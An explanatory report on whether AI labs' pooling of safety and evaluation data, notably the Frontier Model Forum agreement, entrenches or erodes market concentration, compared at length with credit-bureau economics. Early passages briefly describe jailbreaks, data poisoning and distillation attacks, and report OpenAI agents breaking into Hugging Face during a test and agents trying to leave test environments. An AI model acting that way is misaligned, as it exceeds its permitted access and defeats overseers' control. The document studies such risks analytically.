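# Does pooling safety incident and evaluation data among AI labs entrench or erode concentration?

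## What safety data do AI labs share, and how could sharing change who leads the market?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. As they test and sell these models, they learn which users try to misuse them, which prompts get past their safeguards, what damage the models have caused, and which dangerous tasks they can carry out. Since 2025, six large technology companies have exchanged part of this knowledge under a formal agreement. A pool is an arrangement like this one, in which several firms put safety data where the others can read it.

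The usual argument for pooling is that it would make AI safer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure risks a race to the bottom on safety, and that joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce the most serious risks, though fear of antitrust law may deter labs from working together. But the firms in a pool also compete for the same customers, and knowledge that makes a model safer often makes it easier to sell. Pooling may therefore benefit established frontier labs (the leaders) and the new or much smaller labs competing with them (the entrants) very unequally, or benefit one group at the other's expense.

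### Four kinds of safety data

Records of hostile users and attacks show who tried to abuse a model and how. They can include account details, an attacker's methods, and technical traces that could help another company recognise the same attacker. The clearest recent example concerns distillation, in which a developer prompts one AI model to generate outputs and uses them to train a different model (Toner 2026, testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee). A weaker lab can copy some of a stronger lab's results this way without repeating the research. Toner noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all publicly released information about distillation attacks on their services. The three companies also share information privately through an industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect attempts that break their terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic,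 Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A lab outside that exchange can learn that such attacks happen, but probably not which accounts to block.

Another kind of safety data describes weaknesses in models rather than the people attacking them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the material from which a model learns. Labs find many such flaws through red-teaming, in which they pay people or run programs to attack a model before others do. A prompt that defeats one lab's model may well defeat another's, so a rival's red-team finding can save a lab the work of discovering the flaw itself. But people can also use the same prompt to misuse a model, which gives labs a reason to publish selectively. Anthropic has published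 several jailbreaks, and OpenAI publishes reports on the hostile groups it catches. In both cases, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other member firms.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke its limits. During a security test in 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 counts this break-in among the reasons the leading labs now want common standards. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent tries to leave its test environment and a barrier stops it.

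Anyone can read about AI incidents in outline. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards that draws on news articles and uses AI to summarise them. One entry, the OECD's *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies* (2026), covers the labs' joint effort against distillation in two sentences, and mentions intellectual property theft, economic losses and possible risks to national security. An engineer would need far more detail to prevent a similar incident. Labs also send some incident reports to governments where the law requires it, but those reports need not reach other labs. Near misses are even harder for outsiders to see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) notes that many will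 fall below the threshold for a formal report, and recommends sharing them through voluntary channels.

The remaining kind of data comes from evaluation suites, which are sets of tests, with scoring rules, that measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves. The results are often public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks and publishes comparisons such as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page also lists open papers on best practices for safety evaluations and on ways to classify tests of biological risk. The test questions are more sensitive. A detailed set of questions about making a pathogen could teach a reader something dangerous, and a developer who has the questions can train a model to pass them. Testers have reason to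 keep some questions secret, so an entrant may know a leader's score but be unable to run the same test.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The most developed pool among frontier labs belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information in three categories:

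- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws*: jailbreaks, poisoned data and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- *Threats*: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is behind them and what methods they use.
- *Capabilities of concern*: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously.

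Two of the categories closely match records of hostile users and model weaknesses. "Capabilities of concern" covers much of what an evaluation would reveal. Incidents have no category of their own, although a flaw discovered through an incident could be shared as a vulnerability. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

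The agreement limits both what members may send and what they may do with the data. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, improving safeguards, designing safety evaluations and planning for incidents. A member may also use the information to develop its models, for instance by generating artificial training examples that close a known safety gap. It may not use a rival's report of a new capability to build that capability faster.

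These limits reduce the pool's commercial value but do not eliminate it. Suppose a bank will buy an AI assistant only if it resists attempts to extract customer data. A lab that learns of a new extraction method from a rival and protects its assistant against it has used the information for a permitted safety purpose, and has also improved its chance of winning the contract. No rule about purposes could separate the two effects. The Forum's list of permitted uses comes with no description of audits or penalties, so it is also hard to judge how much the limits constrain labs.

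In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said it had also used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the first year of the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

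All of this comes from the Forum itself, which gives no numbers, such as how many flaws were shared. It also does not name the firms that contributed most or describe any case in which one lab repaired a model because of another's warning. The Bloomberg Law report offers some outside support that sharing happens, but only for three of the six firms and only for distillation. The firms therefore very likely do share information, but how much they share, and which of them give more than they receive, is unknown.

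As of May 2026, only the six members took part. The Forum planned to pilot sharing with other frontier companies and said its longer-term aim was to raise the baseline of safety knowledge across the industry. It also intended to distribute tools too sensitive to publish. The effect on competition depends heavily on how far, and on what terms, the Forum carries out these plans.

### How to measure concentration

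Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists commonly measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percentage points. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index depends on how unequal the firms are as well as how many there are.

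Take an invented market with four firms, and let an entrant win 10 points of share from the largest.

| Firm | Share before | Square | Share after | Square |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 1,600 | 30 | 900 |
| B | 30 | 900 | 30 | 900 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| D | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Entrant | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| **Index** | | **3,000** | | **2,400** |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. That number rises from about 3.3 at the start to about 4.2 at the end.

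An entrant's effect on concentration depends on whose customers it wins. If it takes *x* points from a firm with a share of *s*, the index falls by 2*x*(*s* − *x*). Taking ten points from A lowers the index by 600, as in the table, while taking ten from C lowers it by only 200. Taking all ten of D's points leaves the index unchanged, because one small firm has replaced another. If A absorbs D's customers and nobody enters, the index rises to 3,800. A pool could therefore help a newcomer launch a product without making the market less concentrated, if the newcomer's customers all come from other small labs.

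### The frontier market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the frontier. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra together at the top of the index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of valuable professional work and called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive but overrated improvement. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are a few months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag as the time since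 a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. By this method, on 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), which compared the top open model with the closed frontier in October.

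This kind of lag grows until the next open model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. Among earlier flagship releases, Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, so followers have stayed within a few months of the leaders for over two years. The comparison leaves out models that labs have built but not released, so the true lag could be larger.

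Open-weight developers are also an imperfect stand-in for entrants. Amazon, which makes Ergo, is one of the six companies in the Forum's pool, while small labs with closed models do not appear in these figures.

A lead in capability also doesn't translate directly into market share, from which the concentration index is calculated. A customer may prefer a slightly weaker model at a lower price. In September, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one widely used index, at 60% of the price. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that competition had spread beyond "the OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". They pointed to Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, which processed over 40 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day, twice the volume of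 OpenAI's developer interface at the end of March. The comparison may overstate Fireworks's lead, since OpenAI's volume may have grown after March. A business that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines uses AI without paying a lab for it, so an index based on revenue would leave out that use and show a more concentrated market than an index based on use.

### Why compare labs with lenders?

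Pools of AI safety data are too new to show much about how sharing affects market shares, but credit markets have a much longer record. A credit bureau collects information from many lenders about how borrowers repay their debts and supplies it to lenders deciding on new loans. Some bureaus are private companies, and in some countries a central bank runs a similar public register.

When a shopkeeper has borrowed from the same bank for eight years and never missed a payment, that bank, the incumbent lender, knows she is a safe customer. A second bank doesn't know her history, so it may refuse her or charge a high rate in case she is a bad risk. If both banks report to a credit bureau, the second bank can look up her history and make a competitive offer. Sharing therefore helps a rival take one of the incumbent's best customers, but it also lets the incumbent check its own new applicants, some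 of whom may have defaulted elsewhere.

Credit bureaus are a useful comparison because their members are rivals, and each lender hands over data that the others could use against it. Similarly, a lab that shares safety data revealing a weakness warns its competitors, and may also show them where its own product is poor. Like arrangements for sharing safety data, credit bureaus differ in how much they collect and who may read it. Economists have studied what happened to prices, entry and market shares after lenders began to share.

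Data on hostile users most closely resembles the credit records that banks share. A record that someone abused one lab's service helps a second lab turn that person away, much as a record of default helps a second bank. A jailbreak has no such obvious counterpart in loan files, because it is a fact about a product rather than a customer.

### Two opposed hypotheses

One hypothesis is that pooling lowers the cost of entry. A new lab has to discover how people will attack its model, build tests for dangerous abilities and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Much of that expense comes before the first sale, and it weighs more heavily on a firm with few customers to spread it over. If the lab could read what the leaders have learned, it could spend less, or sooner reach the standard that cautious customers demand. There does seem to be a gap in safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught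 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model. The model was only a few months behind its American rivals on cyber and biology tasks, yet it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology requests that the testers set. That could be because followers lack safety knowledge, but the result fits equally well with a developer that had the knowledge and chose not to put effort into refusals, in which case access to a pool would change little.

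The rival hypothesis is that pooling strengthens the firms inside the pool. Each of six members can learn from the other five, while a lab outside must find the same flaws at its own expense, which widens the cost gap between leaders and entrants. Joint detection of distillation adds to the effect by closing a route, legitimate or not, by which weaker labs have tried to catch up. The firms that pool data may also set the rules for everyone else. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the three leaders hope to launch a self-regulatory body by early 2027, with standards for testing models and reporting incidents. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian lab Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working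 to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has a competitive interest in making that accusation, and the leaders have an interest in describing their cooperation as a public service.

Under the first hypothesis, the four-firm market's HHI would fall from 3,000 toward 2,400 as an entrant with cheaper access to safety knowledge wins customers from firm A. Under the second, it would rise toward 3,800 as customers leave firm D for a larger lab that can show them a safer model.

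## Why do lenders share borrower records with rivals, and when does that protect incumbents?

Credit bureaus normally admit a bank only if it reports its own customers' records, even though this exposes its best customers to rivals. Jappelli and Pagano (2000), in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, survey reasons banks might still gain from sharing. They separate black information (defaults and late payments) from white information (everything else, such as income, total debts and line of business). Some of the motives they discuss lead an incumbent to give up part of its advantage over a newcomer. Other economists have built models in which sharing makes the incumbent safer or more profitable.

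### Better information about strangers

The same two economists, Pagano and Jappelli, had built the pioneering model seven years earlier in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993). The model starts from adverse selection, where a firm cannot tell good customers from bad and so attracts too many of the bad. Fernández Ruiz (2015) goes through the model step by step in *Los modelos de intercambio de información crediticia*.

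Suppose a country has many towns, each with one bank. A bank knows which of the customers who have always lived in its town are safe and which are risky, but it can't tell safe newcomers from risky ones. It can therefore charge safe and risky residents different rates, but has to offer all newcomers the same rate. If that rate is high, safe newcomers may not apply, because they expect to pay it in full. Risky newcomers mind less, since they will often fail to repay.

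Every newcomer has left a record with the bank in their old town. If the banks exchange records through a credit bureau, each can price loans to newcomers as accurately as loans to residents. The gain is larger when more people move and when demand for loans is higher. Having many banks also helps, because they split the fixed cost of running the bureau.

Sharing borrower records can raise or lower total lending. Lending rises if safe newcomers had stopped applying for loans, because sharing brings them back. It falls if everyone was already borrowing at a middling interest rate, with safe newcomers subsidising risky ones. Sharing ends that subsidy, and risky newcomers cut their borrowing by more than safe ones increase theirs.

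Pagano and Jappelli first assume that no bank can lend outside its own town, then let each bank lend in the neighbouring town at an extra cost per loan. The local bank quotes its rates first and the neighbour responds. Without shared records, the neighbour can compete only for risky customers, who pay the highest rates. With shared records, it can make a suitable offer to every customer, so the local bank can earn no more on any of them than the neighbour's extra cost. If a loan of 100 costs an extra 3 to make from the next town, the local bank earns 3 per customer.

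Lenders fear entrants because of this loss. When rivals face higher extra costs, an incumbent risks less by sharing and is more willing to join a bureau. Voluntary sharing is therefore most likely where outsiders are least able to use the shared records.

When banks share records in this model, the local bank lowers its rates just enough to keep all its customers. Borrowers benefit, but one lender still holds the whole market in each town, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index stays at 10,000. Pooling data can therefore make a market more competitive without changing its measured concentration.

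Fernández Ruiz describes a laboratory experiment in which Brown and Zehnder tested the model's account of lenders' motives. Participants played lenders who each knew the quality of the borrowers in one sector, and a computer played the borrowers. The lenders decided whether to join a bureau before learning whether the borrowers would move. The experimenters varied the chance of a move (25% or 75%) and the cost of lending in a neighbouring sector (60 or 160). A lower cost meant stronger competition.

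| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Borrowers rarely move** | 56% joined | 47% joined |
| **Borrowers often move** | 90% joined | 86% joined |

Both effects went in the predicted direction. More borrower movement raised participation by 34 to 39 percentage points, while stronger competition lowered it by only 4 to 9, so fear of rivals deterred few lenders from joining. However, the competitor in the experiment was another established lender who could also join the bureau and contribute records. An incumbent might react more strongly to a newcomer with no records to contribute.

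### Giving up future profits to make borrowers work harder

An informational rent is the extra profit a firm earns because it knows something its rivals do not. *Endogenous Communication among Lenders and Entrepreneurial Incentives* (Padilla and Pagano, 1997) describes a case in which a bank would willingly give up this rent.

Suppose a baker can make her business more likely to succeed by putting in more effort. Only her bank will learn that she is a good customer. She expects it to use this advantage to charge her a high rate on her next loan, which would take most of what her effort had earned. So she puts in less effort, and her risk of default rises. Economists call this a hold-up problem. In the worst case, so many borrowers reduce their effort that lending collapses.

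The bank can solve the problem by committing in advance to share what it learns. Other banks will then compete for the baker's next loan, so she can expect a lower rate and has more reason to work hard. The bank loses some of its future profit, but fewer of its current loans go bad. It gains overall if the reduction in current losses is larger than the future profit it gives up.

This works only if the bank also has some informational advantage at the start, so that it can keep part of the benefit from the borrower's extra effort. If several equally informed banks were competing for her first loan, they would have to pass that benefit on to her.

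The commitment to share also has to be credible, because once the baker has done the work, her bank would prefer to keep her record secret. A bureau with binding rules can prevent that, but an informal promise probably could not.

Lenders have a further reason to share records when customers borrow from several banks at once. *Multiple-Bank Lending, Creditor Rights and Information Sharing* (Bennardo, Pagano and Piccolo, 2008) shows that these customers take on too much debt if the law protects creditors poorly. Under some conditions, a bank will also make risky loans at its competitors' expense. According to Jappelli and Pagano, a record of each borrower's total debts removes the incentive to borrow secretly from many lenders. A bank therefore has reason to join the pool to protect its existing loans, even if no customer ever changes banks.

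### Why sharing only defaults can work better than sharing everything

Even if sharing improves borrowers' behaviour, sharing more may not improve it further. Padilla and Pagano show why in *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (1999 working paper, published in 2000).

Their model has good borrowers, who succeed with a probability that depends on their effort, and bad borrowers, who always default. Two banks compete for customers neither knows. By the time of the next loan, each bank has learned which of its own customers are good and refuses to lend to the bad ones again.

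The interest rates follow from the share of good borrowers, *γ*, and their chance of success, *p*. When funds cost nothing, a bank that cannot tell borrowers apart breaks even if they repay 1/(*γp*) for each unit borrowed. A bank that knows a borrower is good needs only 1/*p*. If a rival sees that someone has defaulted, but knows nothing else about them, the chance that this person is in fact a good borrower is

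*γ*(1 − *p*) / [*γ*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *γ*)].

Suppose 90 of every 100 borrowers are good, each with an 80% chance of success, and the other 10 always default. The probability that a defaulter is a good borrower is then 0.18/0.28, or about 64%. The table shows the rates good borrowers pay, assuming a successful project earns enough to cover them.

| What the banks share | First loan | Next loan after repaying | Next loan after defaulting |
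|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 25% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| Defaults only | 25% | 25% | 94.4% |
| Each borrower's true quality | 38.9% | 25% | 25% |

At a given level of effort, the expected total interest over the two loans is 63.9 points in every row. The rows differ in how much a default raises the borrower's next rate. When banks share only defaults, a default raises that rate by 69.4 points, so good borrowers try harder to avoid one. When banks share true quality, a good borrower who defaults keeps her good reputation everywhere, so she tries no harder than she would if the banks shared nothing. Sharing only defaults may even push borrowers into more effort than is worthwhile.

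In this model, full sharing can also stop lending that would be viable without the pool. A bank lending to strangers must charge 38.9% interest to break even on the first loan. If it expects to profit later from its private knowledge, it can charge 25% and recover the loss on the next loan. Banks that agree to share everything give up that later profit, so they can't offer the lower rate, and lending stops if borrowers cannot afford 38.9%.

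This contradicts the 1997 result, in which sharing information about borrowers' quality increased their effort. The two models differ in how much banks compete at the start. In the 1997 model, banks start with captive customers and can exploit them throughout, so sharing lowers the total those customers pay. In the later model, banks compete for the first loan by offering a discount equal to their expected future rents, so sharing changes only when borrowers pay, not how much they pay overall.

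Which data lenders share also affects which customers a rival can win. If they share defaults, rivals can see that borrowers who repaid are good, so the borrowers' own bank earns nothing extra on them. The bank keeps an advantage with good borrowers who defaulted through bad luck. Because it knows they are good, it could lend to them at 25%, while a rival would have to charge 94.4% to break even. By charging just under the rival's rate, the bank makes an expected profit of about 55.6 on each loan of 100 to them.

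A pool of black information therefore opens only part of the market. The model probably overstates the size of that part, because it assumes that bad borrowers always default, so a single repaid loan proves that a borrower is good. A real lender would usually want a longer record.

### What a newcomer is up against without the records

A bank that is new to a market has no lending records there and tends to attract a riskier mix of applicants. In the model in *Adverse Selection as a Barrier to Entry in the Banking Industry* (Dell'Ariccia, Friedman and Marquez, 1999), established banks learn about borrowers by lending to them, then refuse to refinance the riskier ones. Some of the rejected borrowers apply to the new bank, which cannot distinguish them from people seeking their first loan. Two banks can operate in this market while competing on price, but there is no equilibrium in which a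 third enters.

Gobbi and Bofondi (2003), in *Endogenous Barriers to Entry into Credit Markets*, add that incumbents are likely to judge creditworthiness more accurately than entrants. *Entry in Banking Markets* offers some evidence that such barriers matter in practice. Using data on US bank branches from 1981 to 2016, it concludes that adverse selection is a key determinant of market structure.

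An invented example shows how large the advantage can be. An incumbent bank has 100 borrowers who each want a loan of 100. Seventy are safe and always repay, and the other 30 are risky and repay half the time. Funds cost nothing, and the incumbent knows which borrowers are safe.

An outside lender that cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones expects 85 of every 100 loans to be repaid, 70 by safe borrowers and 15 by risky ones. To get back the 10,000 it lends, it must charge 100/85 − 1, or 17.6%. If the incumbent quotes first, it can keep its safe borrowers by offering them slightly less than that. It then earns up to 17.6 on each safe loan, or about 1,235 in total, although these borrowers carry no risk.

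The outsider can expect to lose money even at the break-even rate because of the winner's curse, in which a bidder tends to win when a better-informed rival doesn't want the prize. Suppose the outsider offers everyone 17.6% and the incumbent can respond. The incumbent offers its 70 safe borrowers 17.5% and lets the others go. The outsider is left with 30 risky loans and can expect to get back 1,765 of the 3,000 it lent, a loss of about 1,235.

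The outsider gains little by raising its rate, because the incumbent can keep undercutting it for the safe borrowers. The outsider would have to charge 100% to break even on the risky borrowers alone. If it foresees this, it may not bid, and the incumbent can then charge even its safe customers more than 17.6%.

Full sharing removes both problems. The outsider can identify the 70 safe borrowers and offer them loans at close to 0%, since they always repay. The incumbent has to match that offer and loses its 1,235. The outsider can also identify the risky borrowers and either charge them 100% or turn them away. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a pool to help entrants, provided the bureau admits a lender with few records to contribute.

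It also suggests another motive for sharing. A bank that is an incumbent in one market may be an outsider in another, and may give up some rents at home to expand elsewhere. That would fit the evidence from a US credit bureau, where *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2016) found that small lenders accounted for most of the expansion into new markets after joining.

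### Revealing some good borrowers to keep a rival out

An incumbent can make some of its borrowers much less attractive to an outsider by revealing which of the others are safe. Suppose it identifies 40 of its 70 safe borrowers. The outsider can now compete for those 40, but the remaining group has 30 safe borrowers and 30 risky ones. On average, only 75% of loans to this group will be repaid, so the outsider's break-even interest rate for this group rises from 17.6% to 33.3%.

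Disclosure can still reduce the incumbent's profit. If competition takes away all profit on the 40 known borrowers, the incumbent earns at most 33.3 on each of the other 30, or 1,000 in total, compared with 1,235 if it had disclosed nothing. In this simple version, the incumbent earns less as it reveals more safe borrowers.

Sharing records can raise an incumbent's profit if the rival would enter anyway. That could happen if some borrowers can change banks easily, because the rival could then attract enough safe ones to cover its losses on the risky ones. Suppose competition with this rival would leave the incumbent with an average profit of 10 on each of its 70 safe borrowers, or 700 in total. If it shares the records of 40 of them, it still earns 400 from that group. If the rival then avoids the other 60 borrowers, the incumbent can earn up to 1,000 on the 30 safe ones among them, for a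 total of up to 1,400.

*Entry and Strategic Information Display in Credit Markets* (Bouckaert and Degryse, 2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2006) finds that partial disclosure can limit the scale of entry when the gap in information is moderate, and that banks share voluntarily only when the gap is small. This fits the example. If the gap is very large, the outsider would stay away regardless, and the incumbent would give up profits for nothing. If it is small, removing some of the good borrowers is unlikely to make the rest risky enough to deter a rival.

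In practice, a bank could reveal good borrowers by reporting defaults, because naming the customers who defaulted also clears those who did not. *Softening Competition by Enhancing Entry* (Bouckaert and Degryse, 2002) describes its entry result as one in which incumbents disclose information about defaulters. Good borrowers who defaulted through bad luck stay hidden among the bad ones, as they did in Padilla and Pagano's model. So a bureau that collects only black information, meaning records of defaults, might exist because it disciplines borrowers, because it protects incumbents, or both, and an observer could not tell which from its rules alone.

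### When agreed sharing softens competition

The incumbent in the previous example already had its customers, but banks first have to win them, and they compete harder when they expect each customer to be profitable later. An agreement to share records can weaken this early competition by reducing the profit a bank forgoes when a rival wins the customer.

The *Softening Competition* paper models two equal banks that decide, before they have any customers, whether to commit to disclosing what they learn about their borrowers. Each bank then competes for new borrowers, finds out which of its own are good, and may try to poach the other's. Switching costs vary among borrowers.

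Suppose there are 100 borrowers, of whom 99 are good and one never repays. Each loan is again 100 and funds cost nothing. Switching costs are spread evenly between 0 and 18, and one bank won all the customers in the first round. In the model's next round, this bank charges its good borrowers 12%, while its rival offers them 6%. The third of good borrowers whose switching costs are below 6 move to the rival. The original bank earns 66 × 12 = 792 and the rival earns 33 × 6 = 198.

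If the first bank keeps its records secret, the prices for good borrowers are the same, but the poacher also lends to the one bad borrower. It loses 100 on that loan and ends up with only 98.

| | Records disclosed | Records secret |
|---|---:|---:|
| Later profit of the bank that won the customers | 792 | 792 |
| Later profit of the bank that lost them | 198 | 98 |
| Amount worth sacrificing to win them | 594 | 694 |
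| Total profit of each bank | 198 | 98 |

The banks compete in the first round until winning is worth no more than losing. Disclosure makes losing more profitable, so they offer 594 in early discounts instead of 694, and each ends up with 198 instead of 98. Half of their combined gain of 200 comes from avoiding one bad loan, and the other half comes from giving good borrowers smaller discounts.

If two or more of the hundred borrowers were bad, the poacher would lose money without the records and stay away, so disclosure would open the market to it. The working paper concluded that banks would still choose to disclose, but Bouckaert, Degryse and colleagues (2008), in *Softening Competition by Inducing Switching in Credit Markets*, corrected an error in the published version. After the correction, disclosure may still arise in equilibrium, but only if adverse selection is not too harsh. This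 matters for entrants because they need the records most where bad borrowers are common, which is where an incumbent is least likely to volunteer them.

*Information Sharing in Banking* (Gehrig and Stenbacka, 2000) reaches a similar conclusion about banks that agree in advance to share. In its model, there is one bank at each end of a street, and borrowers along the street prefer the nearer bank. If the banks keep their records private, each will have a monopoly over its existing customers in the second round, so both cut their rates sharply in the first round to win as many as possible. If they have agreed to share, a customer won in the first round brings less profit in the second, so neither bank cuts its first-round rates as far.

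In Gehrig and Stenbacka's model, banks can profit from sharing borrower records. If a bank's profit from one ordinary round of competition is 100, good borrowers succeed half the time, and future profits count as much as present ones, each bank earns 150 over both rounds with sharing and 87.5 without it. Sharing makes borrowers pay more overall, so they put in less effort, the reverse of what Padilla and Pagano found in 1997. Gehrig and Stenbacka conclude that a ban on sharing would improve welfare in many such markets. Sharing only defaults makes no difference in their model, because only borrowers who failed the first time need a second loan, and default records don't show which of them are good.

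That conclusion does not hold in every market. *Information sharing and lending market competition under strong adverse selection* (Fernández-Ruiz and García-Cestona, 2012) extends a later version of the model to markets where fewer borrowers are good. Agreeing to share records still raises the banks' profits. If good borrowers are very scarce, banks would not try to poach rivals' borrowers without the records, so sharing prevents no bad loans and good borrowers pay for the banks' higher profits. If good borrowers are somewhat more common, banks without records sometimes poach anyway and finance hopeless projects. Sharing prevents these loans, and the savings can be large enough to leave good borrowers better off too.

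In the switching-cost models, sharing records can increase both switching and bank profits. The effect on concentration depends on how borrowers were divided among banks beforehand. If one bank has all the good borrowers and shared records let a rival take a third of them, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index falls from 10,000 to about 5,560. If two banks start with half each and each takes a third of the other's customers, the index stays at 5,000.

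These models also have only two banks, so the entrant is the other bank. Bouckaert and Degryse note that with more banks, sharing still softens competition only if the banks that might poach borrowers do not compete away all the profit from doing so. An open pool with many capable rivals is therefore less likely to soften competition than a closed one shared by a few.

### Predictions for entry

The models differ mainly in which lenders already have customers, how much the lenders reveal, and whether an outsider can see it. Sharing all borrower information with an outsider reduces the incumbent's advantage, but sharing only some of that information can preserve it. An agreement between two established banks can raise their profits without any new lender entering the market.

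| Model | Main assumptions | Prediction for entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pagano and Jappelli | Each bank knows its own town, and neighbours can lend there at extra cost | Sharing strengthens the threat of entry and lowers prices, but incumbents keep their customers |
| Padilla and Pagano on effort | Banks begin with captive customers, and borrowers choose how hard to work | Rivals can compete for borrowers later, and incumbents' future profits fall |
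| Padilla and Pagano on defaults | Banks compete for strangers, then learn who is good | Rivals can compete for borrowers who repaid, but not for good borrowers who defaulted |
| Dell'Ariccia and colleagues | Two banks have private records and a third has none | The third bank cannot enter |
| Bouckaert and Degryse on entry | An incumbent chooses how much to reveal | Partial disclosure can limit entry when the information gap is moderate |
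| Bouckaert and colleagues, correcting the softening model | Two equal banks can commit to disclose, and switching costs vary | Disclosure makes poaching more profitable, but banks choose it only when adverse selection is not too harsh |
| Gehrig and Stenbacka | Two equal banks agree to share before they have customers | No new bank enters, and the existing pair earn more |
| Fernández-Ruiz and García-Cestona | As above, with switching costs and few good borrowers | Each bank can poach more safely from the other, and both earn more |

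## What happened to competition when lenders began to share?

Studies of credit bureaus use "competition" to mean several things, and a result about one may not hold for another. Switching is easier when a customer can get a good offer from another lender. Entry happens when a lender starts serving a market where it had no customers, whether it is a new company or an existing one from a neighboring state. Concentration falls only if market shares become more equal. Switching and entry can happen without changing the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration, as when two equal banks swap customers or a newcomer replaces a small rival.

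Economists have measured switching more often than concentration, probably because measuring switching takes less data. A sample of loan files can show that borrowers changed lenders, but calculating market shares requires figures for every lender in the market.

### A voluntary bureau for equipment loans

The most detailed evidence comes from PayNet, a US credit bureau founded in 2001. Its members finance trucks, tractors, copiers and other equipment, mostly for small businesses. Before PayNet, these lenders regularly approved loans without knowing whether the applicant had repaid similar loans from other lenders. PayNet required each new member to share its past, current and future contracts, and gave nonmembers no access to the data.

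In *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (2021), Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland followed 218 lenders that joined an information-sharing system between 2001 and 2014, including eight of the ten largest in the business. Because members had to supply old records, the economists could see how each lender behaved before it joined. They drew a random sample of 20,000 borrowers with over 400,000 contracts, and treated each type of equipment in each of nine US regions as a separate market.

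Only 23 of the 218 lenders joined in the first two years. They were typically large, worked in many regions and financed many kinds of equipment. They also had less to lose by sharing, because borrowers in their existing markets already changed lenders fairly often. In the markets they might enter next, borrowers rarely switched, which suggests that incumbents' private knowledge was keeping other lenders out.

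Lenders waited an average of 5.2 years before joining the bureau. A lender joined about a year and a half sooner if the switching rate in its home markets was one standard deviation above average. It joined about a year and a half later if the switching rate was that much higher in the markets it could expand into, because it could enter those markets without the bureau's help. Lenders with large shares of their home markets also waited longer, as did those that specialised in a few kinds of equipment.

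*Economics of Voluntary Information Sharing* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2018), an earlier version of the research, found the same pattern using market concentration instead of switching. Lenders that joined early came from less concentrated markets and could expand into more concentrated ones. This fits Pagano and Jappelli's prediction that lenders weigh better information about borrowers they don't know against the loss of their own customers.

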